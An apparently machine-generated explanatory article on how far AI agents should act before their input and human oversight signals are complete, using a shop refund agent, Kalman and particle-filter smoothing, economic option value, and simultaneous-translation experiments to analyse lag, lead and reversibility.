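# How far AI agents should act before their inputs and oversight signals are complete

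## What it means to act on incomplete information

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to other software, that carries out a task by taking actions such as querying a database, editing a file, sending a message or moving money. An agent can often act before it has all the relevant information. The user may still be talking, a database query may still be running, and the person who checks the agent's work may not review it for hours. Acting early saves time but is sometimes a mistake.

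Engineers increasingly design systems to act on incomplete input. Google Cloud's *Message Preview* shows human support staff what a customer is typing before the customer sends it, so they can start checking on an order. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) give a language model the same head start, because a spoken conversation feels natural only if replies come within about a second, and an agent that reasons and calls tools can need several. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026), a paper on voice agents that call tools while they listen, traces the idea to a 2022 system by Zhou and colleagues that predicted a whole command from the start of a sentence and began running parts of it.

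### A refund for a kettle

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that reads messages as customers type them. One customer writes, at about a word a second, "Order 5512 arrived damaged. I want my money back, but only for the kettle." The order held a $40 kettle and a $60 toaster. The agent takes three seconds to look up the order, then issues a refund, and at some point a member of staff reviews what it did. DeepL advertises a roughly similar agent that reads a ticket, checks the customer's subscription against company policy and processes the refund, with an optional pause for human approval.

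When this agent acts, it may lack the rest of the message. Nine words in, the customer has asked for their money back and the natural reading is $100. Five words later the right figure is $40. How much an early start can help depends on where in the sentence the decisive word falls. Galbraith (2026), in *When Does Streaming Tool Use Help?*, gives the case of someone asking who makes the console called the PlayStation: the only useful word comes last, so no early search can find the answer. Say a message has $n$ words, the agent has what it needs for a tool call after word $t^*$, the customer adds $\delta$ words a second, and the tool takes $L$ seconds. The part of the tool's running time that disappears behind the remaining typing is then

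$$H = \min\left(L,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{n - t^*}{\delta}\right)\right).$$

The order number is the second of the kettle message's 14 words, so twelve seconds of typing remain, enough to hide the entire three-second lookup. If the order number were the 13th word, typing would hide only one second of the lookup. Galbraith points out that $H$ counts only the benefit. It cannot go below zero, so it leaves out any time lost to a wrong early call.

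The agent may also lack the result of its own earlier step. If it issues the refund before the database returns a result, it is guessing that the order exists and is still within the return period. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an agent makes an unverified assumption like this at step two and builds later steps on it, until little of what it is working from is based on the actual state of things. A chatbot can still hedge at that point, but an agent has already acted on the assumption, for example by sending an email.

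An agent may also lack an overseer's verdict. Even with the customer's whole message and the order record, an agent handling a refund can misread the refund policy or not know that this customer has reported four broken kettles since spring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors and that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions, so someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running. If that is right, the verdict gives the agent information it could not have got by reading further.

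Control theory has a related classification of delays. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) uses three types from Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003): an observation may describe the world as it was $k$ steps ago, an action may take effect $k$ steps late, or a reward may arrive some steps after the action that earned it. The half-typed message and the slow database both look like observation delays. A late verdict is closest to a late reward, but the match is loose because a reviewer can also stop the agent, not just score it.

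### Lag, look-ahead and latency

*Lag* is how long a system waits after a point in its input, measured in time or units of input, before it commits an output for that point. If the agent starts the lookup as soon as it has read "5512", its lag is zero. If it holds the refund until two words after "back", its lag is two words. *Look-ahead* is the later input a system sees before it commits an output for an earlier point, so a lag of $k$ units gives a look-ahead of $k$ units. Here the look-ahead is "but only", which is enough to show that $100 is probably wrong, but the agent needs all five words after "back" to learn the right amount. The *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026), on speech recognition, notes that look-ahead supplies only information that later audio would have supplied anyway. Its effect is to let the model process more audio before it commits the text.

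Statisticians have older names for the same positions. *Backward Smoothing versus Fixed-Lag Smoothing in Particle Filters* (2026) considers estimates of a system's state at time $n$ from observations up to time $j$. This is prediction when the observations end before time $n$ ($n > j$), filtering when they end at $n$ ($n = j$), and smoothing when they continue past it ($n < j$). An agent that refunds at the word "back" is filtering. One that waits two more words is smoothing with a lag of two, and one that acts on a guess about what the database will return is predicting. The lag may be constant, as in the wait-$k$ rule of simultaneous translation, or it may vary, as in *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (2026), where the recogniser waits only when triggered by a measure of its own uncertainty.

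In planning and games, "look-ahead" also means working out future moves before choosing one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this inside the chess engine Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and Cruz (2025) followed up in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. A chess engine computes those moves itself. Here, the term refers only to look-ahead like the refund agent's, which is text that a customer has actually typed.

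*Latency* is the delay between when someone wants an output or action and when it comes. If the customer presses send at second 14 and the refund goes out at second 17, the latency is three seconds. Latency is different from lag, though people often confuse them. An agent that waits five words while the customer is still typing has a lag of five words but may add nothing to latency. Each second it waits for a reviewer after the customer has pressed send adds a second to latency.

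*Reliability* is the probability that an action is the one that complete information would have supported. If ninety out of a hundred messages that open with the same nine words are requests to refund the whole order, a $100 refund at word nine has a reliability of 0.9. Reliability is measured against the complete information, not the outcome. Even if the customer dropped the kettle and lied about it, a $40 refund was still the action that the message, the order record and the policy supported.

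### Running ahead of the reviewer

An *oversight signal* is any judgement on an agent's action from a person or a checking system, such as an approval, alarm, review or correction. *Oversight delay* is the time between an action and the point when a signal about it can change what the agent does. The timing of signals varies widely. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective review, real-time intervention and continuous monitoring of the whole system. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), where agents work in a simulated back office, an AI supervisor reviews each irreversible action before the agent takes it. The supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it can intervene only once per run.

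*Lead* is how far an agent has acted beyond the last point that someone or something verified. Even a cautious agent, one with a long lag, can have a long lead. The timeline below follows the kettle message through two agents. Agent A reads the whole message before acting, and a reviewer looks at its log at 5 p.m. Agent B acts on each phrase as soon as it arrives, but stops after each step until the reviewer has checked it.

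| Second | Customer | Agent A | Lead of A | Agent B | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | types "Order 5512" | waits | 0 | looks up the order | 1 step |
| 6 | "…I want" | waits | 0 | reviewer confirms the lookup | 0 |
| 9 | "…my money back" | waits | 0 | refunds $100 | 1 step |
| 13 | "…but only for the" | waits | 0 | reviewer cancels the refund | 0 |
| 14 | "kettle", and sends | looks up the order | 1 step | refunds $40 | 1 step |
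| 17 | | refunds $40 | 2 steps | reviewer confirms the refund | 0 |
| 19 | | has emailed the customer and closed the ticket | 4 steps | | 0 |

For the order number, A has a lag of twelve words and B has a lag of zero. A makes no mistake on this ticket and B makes one, but A gets further ahead of its reviewer with each ticket. After sixty tickets like this one, A is 240 steps ahead, and if it has been misreading the refund policy since morning, it has made that mistake sixty times. B is never more than one step ahead. When the reviewer cancels the $100 refund, B performs a *rollback*, returning to the last verified state and discarding everything it did since.

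The *check interval* is the number of steps an agent takes between two verifications. It is 1 for B and 240 for A. Lead can exceed the check interval when the agent keeps working while the reviewer reads. Suppose an agent submits its work every 20 steps and keeps taking three steps a minute during the ten minutes it waits for a verdict. It will be 50 steps ahead when the verdict comes. The *step error rate* is the probability that a single step goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. If a lookup returns someone else's order and a wrong refund follows, the error is therefore assigned to the lookup.

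A shop can require a reviewer to approve each refund before its agent issues it. This keeps the agent from acting ahead of oversight, but the customer has to wait for the reviewer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that the software hold only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval. The agent could still answer a question about delivery times while the refund is in the queue.

### Steps that can be taken back

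How much a lead matters depends on whether its steps can still be undone. A *provisional action* is a step whose effects the system holds back, or can fully undo, until confirmation comes. A *committed action* is a step whose effects have reached the world and cannot be reversed without some loss. A refund that waits in the shop's own queue is provisional. Once the shop sends it, there is "a very short window" for cancelling, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, after which the refund is committed. Similarly, Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that a merchant can cancel a payment at no cost before it completes, but can only refund it afterwards, possibly for a fee.

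Hooper and colleagues build the distinction into their agent by sorting its tools by hand. Tools that only read information may run early, while the system holds those that change something until a *commit point*. The commit point comes when the user's message is complete and the model has stopped revising its plan. Processors handle memory in much the same way, buffering a write until the instruction behind it is final. But no person checks anything before the commit point, so the system can issue a refund once it has the full message and the order record, even if the reviewer's verdict is still hours away.

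It takes care to establish whether a step can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The refund fails the last two conditions as soon as the money is in the customer's account. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes a similar point about consequences, noting that reverting a local file does not retract a published release. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an interface for supervising agents, uses a rougher scheme in which developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user about the "always" actions, allows the "never" actions, and has a language model decide whether to ask about the "maybe" actions.

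### Why lead needs three units

Lead can be measured in steps, in time, or by the harm that would result if the unverified work turned out to be wrong. These measures can differ widely. An agent that has run a hundred product searches since its last check has a lead of a hundred steps but has risked almost nothing, while an agent that has made one bank transfer has a lead of one step and may have risked the shop's whole balance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the general point that a generated landscape can look boundless and still run in a simulator that anyone can reset, while a short call to another program may affect a live bank or hospital.

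Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of 536 agent tools puts 62 per cent of them in the lowest of five reversibility classes, where read-only calls belong, and 21.5 per cent in the highest, which includes any delivery of content to outsiders. These are draft labels. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he matched the catalogue on 75 of 148 ratings and mostly rated higher where he disagreed, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Waghmare and Sufi also stress that reversibility is different from severity, since an action that can be compensated may still do serious harm first. The same call can also change class within a session. A web request is harmless until the agent has read a customer's file, but after that it could send the contents out.

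Time is a separate unit because some consequences get worse or become irreversible while nobody is checking. A wrong price on the website costs the shop more each hour even if the agent does nothing further, and a refund the shop could have cancelled at 10:01 is final by 10:30. Zhu and Cai caution that a common measure of an agent's ability, how long a person would need for the tasks it can complete, doesn't show how long the agent can safely go unattended.

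### Waiting as an option with a price

Missing information is a reason to wait only if it may arrive soon. A shop's agent dealing with a customer's broken kettle may never learn whether the kettle broke in the van or on the customer's kitchen floor. Waiting won't settle that, so the agent has to go by the odds whenever it acts. But it can see what the customer types in the next five seconds if it waits. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, makes the same distinction for firms deciding when to build. He separates what investors already know, what they will learn only after investing, and what they can learn "at the cost of waiting". Only the last kind affects when to invest.

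Bernanke's rule is to commit now if and only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The $100 refund at word nine has a reliability of 0.9. If each error costs the shop the $60 for the toaster, waiting for the end of the message is worth 0.1 × $60 = $6. Delay loses almost nothing while the customer is still typing, so the agent should wait. It should run the lookup immediately, because a wrong one wastes only a fraction of a cent. Under this rule, only possible bad news is a reason to wait. The chance that the customer's next words will strengthen the case for a refund doesn't count, because the agent would have issued it anyway.

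Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives an example in which a firm does better by waiting, even though building now looks profitable. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year. The widget sells for $100 today, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10 per cent interest, building today has an expected net value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386. A firm that builds today gives up the option to decide later, which is worth more than the extra year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once.

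This reasoning applies only if the step is irreversible and can be taken later instead. If the shop could reverse refunds for free, it would gain nothing by waiting, which is why provisional actions matter so much. If the customer is about to give up and call their bank, the shop may lose the chance to issue the refund later. The investor also learns the price of widgets for free and without error, whereas an agent relies on a reviewer who must be paid, is sometimes mistaken, and may not look at all.

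Whoever runs such an agent therefore has two questions to answer. The first is how much each further word, second or check improves reliability, and how much latency it adds. The second is how far the agent should get ahead of the last verified step, what unit to measure that in, and who has the authority to allow it.

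## What a fixed delay buys

The benefit of waiting is easiest to calculate when an agent estimates a single drifting quantity from noisy readings. Engineers worked out this case in the 1960s, mainly for communication and telemetry systems, and a reader can check the numbers by hand.

Suppose the online shop also sells chilled food, and an agent reads the thermometer in the shop's cold store once an hour. Each reading is off by about a degree. A pallet leaves the store every hour, and the agent must decide whether the store was cold enough at that moment for the pallet to go on sale. For the noon pallet, the agent could decide at noon from the readings so far, which is filtering. It could decide $L$ hours later, with the same wait for every pallet, which is *fixed-lag smoothing*. Or it could wait for the complete record and use every reading, before and after noon, which is full smoothing.

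*On Optimal Linear Smoothing Theory* (Meditch, 1967) calls full smoothing "fixed-interval" and also describes fixed-point smoothing, where the estimate for one chosen moment keeps improving as data arrive. Meditch justifies a lag only by the intuition that an estimate that uses later measurements should have a smaller error than one that doesn't. How much the error shrinks depends on how fast the temperature changes and how inaccurate the thermometer is.

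### The calculation for a drifting temperature

The standard tool for filtering is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps a best estimate of the temperature together with a variance, the expected squared error of that estimate. Every hour it first raises the variance, because the temperature may have moved since the last reading. Then it moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the new reading. This fraction is the *gain*. With an estimate of 4 degrees, a reading of 5 and a gain of 0.6, the new estimate is 4.6.

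Take a busy week, when staff keep opening the door. The temperature follows a random walk, and each hour's movement has a variance of 1, as does the error of each reading. Let $P$ be the variance just after a reading. By the next hour it has grown to $P + 1$. The best gain is the estimate's share of the total uncertainty,

$$K = \frac{P+1}{(P+1)+1},$$

and the new reading leaves a fraction $1-K$ of the variance in place. After many readings the variance settles at a value that each hourly cycle reproduces:

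$$P = (1-K)(P+1) = \frac{P+1}{P+2}, \quad\text{so}\quad P^2 + P - 1 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P = \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.618.$$

The gain is also 0.618. An agent that decides about noon at noon therefore has an error variance of 0.618.

If the agent waits an hour, the 1 p.m. reading corrects the filter's estimate for 1 p.m., and part of that correction also applies to the noon estimate. Just before the reading, the 1 p.m. estimate has a variance of 1.618, of which 0.618 is uncertainty about noon and 1 is movement since then. The agent should therefore shift its noon estimate by 0.618/1.618 ≈ 0.382 of the correction, a fraction equal to $1-K$. The reading cuts the 1 p.m. variance by 1, from 1.618 to 0.618. Variance scales with the square of the fraction, so the noon variance falls by $0.382^2 \approx 0.146$, from 0.618 to 0.472.

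The 2 p.m. reading has to pass back through two hours, and its correction shrinks by 0.382 each time. It takes another $0.382^4 \approx 0.021$ off the variance for noon, which brings it to 0.451. All the readings after that, however many there are, take off less than 0.004 between them, and the variance ends at 0.447. If the hourly movement has variance $q$ and the reading error still has variance 1, the error variance at lag $L$ is

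$$V_L = P - q\sum_{i=1}^{L}(1-K)^{2i}.$$

Another way to get the figure for lag 1 is to treat the 1 p.m. reading as a poor reading of the noon temperature, with an error variance of 2 (1 for the movement and 1 for the thermometer). When two independent estimates are combined, the reciprocals of their variances add. The sum here is $1/0.618 + 1/2 = 2.118$, so the combined estimate has a variance of $1/2.118 = 0.472$.

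The formula is the one-dimensional case of a result that Moore (1973), in *Discrete-Time Fixed-Lag Smoothing Algorithms*, derives for any number of linked quantities. Moore also shows that a fixed-lag smoother is a Kalman filter that estimates past values as well as the current one. In the temperature example, it corrects its estimates for each of the past $L$ hours whenever a reading comes in. The smoother therefore needs only modestly more computation than the original filter, and it is numerically stable whenever that filter is, unlike several earlier designs.

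### Diminishing returns

Each further hour of waiting is worth a fixed fraction, $(1-K)^2$, of the hour before it. The share of the possible gain that the agent has captured at lag $L$ is therefore

$$1 - (1-K)^{2L} = 1 - e^{-2L/\tau}, \quad\text{where}\quad \tau = \frac{-1}{\ln(1-K)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the filter's *time constant*, the number of steps an old error's influence takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. In the busy week, $\tau$ is about one hour. Waiting one hour gives 85 per cent of the maximum benefit of waiting, and waiting two hours gives 98 per cent.

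In a quiet week the door stays shut and the temperature drifts by only about a tenth of a degree an hour, so the movement variance is 0.01. The same steps as before give $P^2 + 0.01P - 0.01 = 0$, and both the variance and the gain settle at 0.095. The filter now gives its previous estimate much more weight than any single new reading, so the influence of old readings fades slowly, and $\tau$ is about ten hours.

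| Lag in hours | Error variance, busy week | Share of possible gain | Error variance, quiet week | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0% | 0.095 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.472 | 85% | 0.087 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.451 | 98% | 0.080 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.447 | 100% | 0.056 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.447 | 100% | 0.051 | 98% |
| All later readings | 0.447 | 100% | 0.050 | 100% |

Moore's rule of thumb, which he credits to a 1969 paper by Brian Anderson, is that a delay of two or three times the filter's dominant (slowest) time constant achieves practically all the possible improvement. This matches the formula, which gives 98 per cent of the gain at two time constants and 99.8 per cent at three, in both busy and quiet weeks.

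The rule concerns the share of the gain, but the gain itself may be small. Moore advises comparing the total improvement with the filter's own variance before using a smoother. For a single stable quantity (the random walk is the limiting case), he finds that smoothing can remove at most half of the filter's error variance, and that a lag of one step can remove at most a quarter. With several linked quantities and good measurements, the improvement can be larger. In the busy week, all future readings together remove 28 per cent of the variance, which reduces the typical error by only 15 per cent, from 0.79 of a degree to 0.67. In the quiet week they remove 48 per cent, but the agent has to hold each pallet for most of a day to get that reduction, so in this model the gain is larger when the necessary delay is longer.

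Whether a delay helps also depends on what the estimate is for. At 3 p.m. the agent can estimate the noon temperature better than it could at noon, but the delay doesn't improve its estimate of the 3 p.m. temperature. That is fine for the decision about the pallet, which depends on the noon temperature. It wouldn't help an agent running the cooling unit, which needs the current temperature, and Moore notes that many control systems can't tolerate even a small delay. An agent working out which item a customer wants refunded can benefit from waiting, as long as the customer doesn't change their mind.

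### When one lag does not fit

An agent can apply the rule only if it knows the time constant and the time constant doesn't change. If the shop sets a lag of two hours, it captures 98 per cent of the gain in busy weeks but only 33 per cent in quiet ones. If it sets twenty hours to suit the quiet weeks, it holds every pallet in a busy week about eighteen hours longer than it needs to. A fixed lag causes the same difficulty in simultaneous translation, since the meaning is clear early in some sentences, while in others the verb comes late.

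*An Adaptive Online Smoother with Closed-Form Solutions and Information-Theoretic Lag Selection* (Andreou, Chen and Li, 2026) studies this problem in turbulent systems such as ocean flows, where long calm stretches alternate with sudden extremes. In these systems, a fixed lag either wastes storage or leaves a large bias. The paper's method chooses a new lag each time a reading arrives. It works backwards from the most recent moment, calculating how much the new reading would change each earlier estimate. It measures this change with relative entropy, which compares the whole probability distribution before and after the update, so it detects a change in uncertainty even when the best guess stays the same. When the change drops below a set tolerance, the method stops and leaves all older estimates unchanged.

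The researchers expect a good adaptive lag to lengthen while an extreme event is building up, because the readings then reveal a lot about how it began. The lag should shorten as the event dies away, since earlier readings have by then settled most of what happened. In their two-variable test model, the hidden variable affects the observed one only through their product. When the observed variable is near zero, it carries almost no information about the hidden one, and these quiet stretches are where later data improve the estimate.

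The lag in this method measures how far back an incoming reading affects the estimates. An agent holding a pallet needs to know instead when it can stop revising its estimate for noon and act. *Particle-based adaptive-lag online marginal smoothing in general state-space models* (Alenlöv and Olsson, 2018) provides a rule for this. Later readings can affect the estimate for noon only through what they reveal about the present, so the algorithm checks how much that estimate varies across the plausible range of present temperatures. Once the variance falls below a tolerance, later readings can't change the estimate much, and the algorithm stops updating it.

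Someone still has to choose the tolerance, but the user may well know how much error they will accept. Choosing a good lag requires estimating how quickly the influence of the system's past states fades, which is hard.

### Lags that are too long

With a Kalman filter, too long a lag delays the estimate but never makes it less accurate. It can reduce accuracy with a particle filter, which engineers use when the system is nonlinear or the noise isn't Gaussian. A particle filter keeps a large set of random guesses about the system's state, called particles. When a reading arrives, the filter copies the particles that fit it and drops those that don't. To smooth with a lag of $L$, it stores the last $L$ values of each particle and copies them along with it. After many rounds of copying, the remaining particles all descend from a few earlier ones, so the estimate for a moment far in the past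 depends on only a handful of distinct guesses, however many particles there are now.

The estimate is therefore biased when the lag is short and erratic when it is long. Alenlöv and Olsson tested fixed lags in powers of two from 1 to 128, using 400 particles on a linear model and a model of stock-market volatility. The best lag was around 8 to 16 in both. Applying Moore's equations to the linear model's parameters gives a time constant of about 7 steps, so the rule of thumb puts the lag at 14 to 22. The best lag is at the low end of this range or a little below it, as expected if long lags also thin out the particles, although the test scored only one moment in the series. Alenlöv and Olsson's adaptive method had about the same variance as the best fixed lag, without tuning. Setting its tolerance far too low required more computing but did not make the estimates more erratic, because the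 method doesn't rely on the copied histories. Alenlöv and Olsson leave open how much bias the early stopping introduces.

The best lag also depends on how many particles the computer can handle. *Backward Smoothing versus Fixed-Lag Smoothing in Particle Filters* reports the lags that minimise error for a 500-reading random walk like the cold store's. With Gaussian movement, the best lag rises from 22 steps with a thousand particles to 53 with ten million. With Cauchy movement, which is mostly small but includes occasional large jumps, it rises from 28 to 108. The best lag grows even though the data are the same, because more particles keep the histories distinct for longer, which makes it safe to use later readings.

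The paper then compares fixed-lag smoothing with backward smoothing, a more thorough method. Backward smoothing runs the filter through the whole record, then works back from the end, reweighting every particle against every particle in the following step. This avoids the thinning problem, but using ten times as many particles takes about a hundred times as long. The error measure is the summed squared difference between the estimated and true probability densities.

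| Method and number of particles | Error, Gaussian | Seconds | Error, Cauchy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag, 10,000 | 0.558 | 1.8 | 1.396 | 1.8 |
| Backward, 10,000 | 0.191 | 2,535 | 0.208 | 1,027 |
| Fixed lag, 1,000,000 | 0.024 | 551 | 0.019 | 1,001 |

Backward smoothing is clearly more accurate than fixed-lag smoothing when both use the same number of particles, but much less accurate for the same computing time, because the fixed-lag smoother can then use a hundred times as many. In the Gaussian case, the fixed-lag smoother has an eighth of the error in under a quarter of the time. Faster approximations of backward smoothing narrow this gap but don't reverse it in the Gaussian case.

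The comparison favours the fixed lag in two ways. Each fixed-lag run used the lag that had come closest to the true answer for its number of particles in earlier tests. In the Cauchy case, the "true" answer also came from a fixed-lag smoother, run with ten million particles. The comparison also covers only one simple model. Still, the margins are large, and they suggest that an agent with limited computing time may do better with a short wait and a rough method than with a complete record and a careful one.

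### What squared error leaves out

All of these results measure the quality of an estimate by some kind of squared distance or information gain. Meditch defines the "optimal" estimate as the one with the smallest mean-square error. By that measure, an estimate that is a degree too warm is as bad as one that is a degree too cold, and the penalty grows gradually with the size of the error. An agent that releases or destroys pallets faces a different kind of loss.

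Suppose a pallet is safe if the store was below 5 degrees, and in a busy week the agent estimates that it was 4 degrees at noon. If the agent decides at once, the chance that the store was above 5 is about 10 per cent. If it waits for all later readings and the estimate is still 4, the chance is about 7 per cent. Suppose also that destroying a good pallet costs the shop $500 and selling a spoiled one costs $20,000 in refunds and recalls, leaving aside any illness. Even after the full wait, the expected cost is over $1,300 for releasing the pallet and less than $500 for destroying it. The time-constant rule would have ended the wait at 2 p.m., with 98 per cent of the gain from waiting, but the agent still shouldn't release the pallet. More readings from the same thermometer won't change that, but a member of staff measuring the yoghurt with a probe might.

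## Translating before the sentence ends

The cold-store calculation works because someone knows how fast the temperature drifts and how far off the thermometer is. There is no formula for the chance that the next word will change the meaning of a sentence, so engineers have had to measure it. They have done so most thoroughly in simultaneous translation, where a system starts translating while the speaker is still talking. Researchers can run the same system with a short wait and a long one, and score both outputs against human translations.

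An ordinary translation system reads the whole sentence before it writes anything. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, proposed a *prefix-to-prefix* model instead, which learns to write the beginning of a translation from the beginning of a sentence. Let $g(t)$ be the number of source words the system has read when it writes output word $t$. The model predicts that word from those $g(t)$ source words and its own earlier output, so a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ has the probability

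$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p\left(y_t \mid x_{\le g(t)},\ y_{<t}\right).$$

The function $g$ can describe any schedule of reading and writing. The simplest one that Ma and colleagues tried is *wait-k*. For a source sentence of $|x|$ words, it is

$$g(t) = \min(k + t - 1,\ |x|).$$

Under wait-3, the system reads three words, then writes one word for each new word it reads. Once the sentence ends, it writes the rest of the translation. The $k$ in wait-$k$ includes the current word. A wait-1 system writes as soon as each word arrives, so its lag is zero by the definition used for the refund agent.

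### Guessing the verb

In Chinese the verb can come last. The sentence *Bùshí zǒngtǒng zài Mòsīkē yǔ Pǔjīng huìwù* is, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet", or "President Bush met with Putin in Moscow" in normal English. A wait-2 system writes "President" after reading two words and "Bush" after three. English needs a verb as the third word, which is due after $g(3) = 2 + 3 - 1 = 4$ source words, when the system has read only "Bush president in Moscow". The Chinese verb is the seventh word.

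The system has to guess the verb, and the wait-2 model correctly wrote "met". The source words for "with" and "Putin" then arrive just as the model needs them, and it has read the whole sentence by the time it has to write "in Moscow". A system that never guessed would have had to wait after "President Bush" until the speaker finished.

The model learned to predict verbs through training. Its training data contained many Chinese sentences that began with someone "in" some place, paired with English sentences that continued with "met". Researchers call this kind of guess *anticipation*.

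### Training for the lag

In 2018, Ma and colleagues tested how well an ordinary translation model works on a wait-k schedule without special training. They trained six Chinese-to-English models, five for schedules from wait-1 to wait-9 and one on full sentences, and ran each model on all six schedules. The scores below are in BLEU, a scale up to 100 based on the short word sequences a translation shares with human references. The test set had 616 sentences with four references each.

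| Model trained for | Run at wait-1 | Wait-3 | Wait-5 | Wait-7 | Wait-9 | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-1 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 15.4 |
| Wait-3 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 18.3 |
| Wait-5 | 30.7 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 22.4 |
| Wait-7 | 31.0 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 23.7 |
| Wait-9 | 26.4 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 28.6 |
| Full sentence | 21.8 | 30.2 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 |

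At wait-1, the model trained for that schedule scores 34.1 and the full-sentence model scores 21.8. With the whole sentence available, the wait-1 model falls to 15.4 and the full-sentence model rises to 43.2. In training, the full-sentence model never had to write a verb before reading one. Given a test sentence about American authorities who were concerned that a Saudi reporter had gone missing, it wrote at wait-3 that "the us authorities have disappeared from saudi reporters". The wait-1 model does worse the more input it receives, presumably because it never learned to use words that far ahead.

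The lag used in training need not exactly match the lag in use. The wait-3 model does slightly better at wait-1 than the model trained for wait-1, and at wait-5 the best model is the one trained for wait-7. Developers should therefore train a system for roughly the lag at which it will act, and a slightly longer training lag does little harm. The mismatch also matters less as the wait grows, and at wait-9 the full-sentence model is only about one point behind.

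When a model is trained and used with the same wait, going from wait-1 to wait-9 closes about three quarters of the gap to full-sentence quality, though the gains shrink less regularly than in the cold store. These are old models, but the result is a warning that an agent like the shop's may be bad at acting on half a message if it learned to issue refunds from complete ones.

### When the speaker says something unusual

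The Chinese sentence about the Saudi reporter has ten words, and the last one means "concerned". The wait-3 model correctly wrote "concerned" after eight words. When Ma and colleagues changed the last word to "dissatisfied", the model still wrote "concerned", which was now wrong. A wait-5 model did not guess and translated the new ending correctly.

The first eight words of the two sentences are identical, so any model that commits itself at that point, even a better wait-3 model, will get one of them wrong. The most it can do is anticipate by writing what speakers usually say next, which fails when someone says something unusual. An agent that refunds $100 as soon as it reads "I want my money back" makes the same kind of guess.

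Human evaluators checked how often the guesses were right, using 100 sentences for each of four language directions. From Chinese to English at wait-3, the model anticipated 2.5 per cent of its words and got 55 per cent of those right. At wait-7 it anticipated only 0.6 per cent, with 67 per cent right. From English to Chinese, only 19 per cent of the guesses were right at wait-3. Chinese puts time phrases early, whereas English often puts them at the end. One English sentence ended "since the founding of new China", but the model had already produced "in recent years". The accuracy figures are based on few words, especially at the longer waits.

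These errors hardly affect a BLEU score because so few words are wrong. A good score is less reassuring for an agent's developer, since the one wrong word might be the amount of a refund.

### Deciding when to read and when to write

A fixed schedule is the same for every sentence and may not match the speaker's pace. An English translation has about 1.25 words for each Chinese word, so after a 20-word sentence a wait-3 system still has eight words to write. Ma and colleagues corrected this lag by having the system write an extra word at every fourth step. They had no such fix for the sentence about the founding of new China, where any wait-k schedule fails and a good system should wait until the end.

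With speech, a fixed schedule usually counts chunks of audio instead of words, so it can force the system to write when no one is speaking. In *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM*, Parcollet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added five seconds of near-silence to the start of English test recordings. The system made up text during the silence, and its score for French on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that here runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.820 to 0.509.

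An *adaptive policy* decides at each moment whether to read more input or write output. One type uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each stretch of input contributes to the next output word. If much of the weight falls on the newest audio, the speaker may still be in the middle of the relevant phrase. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (Tăsădan, Tomanová and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up the weight on the latest 320 milliseconds of audio. The system keeps reading while the total is above a threshold, such as 0.2, and writes once it drops below.

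From French to English, at a lag of 1 to 1.5 seconds, this rule scored 27.7 BLEU and wait-k scored 24.5. From German, wait-k scored a point higher at 1.5 to 2 seconds. Above three seconds, the adaptive rules compared for French were within 0.3 points of each other, so the choice of rule mattered mainly at short lags. Using attention doesn't reliably protect against silence either. In Parcollet and colleagues' test, a different attention rule fell from 0.832 to 0.604.

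*Local agreement* uses only the model's output. The system translates what it has heard so far, translates again when the next chunk arrives, and commits only the opening words that both drafts share. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, give an example from the speech recognition that precedes translation. When the first draft is "the ether near Plasencia" and the second starts "the weather in Palencia reminds me", strict agreement commits only "the". Their softer version also accepts words with similar spellings, so it commits "the weather in Palencia".

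In translation, the softer rule cut the lag by 0.3 to 1 second but noticeably reduced quality. The example shows one way this can happen. Plasencia and Palencia are different Spanish cities, and the strict rule would have waited for another draft to settle which one the speaker meant.

### Learning when to wait

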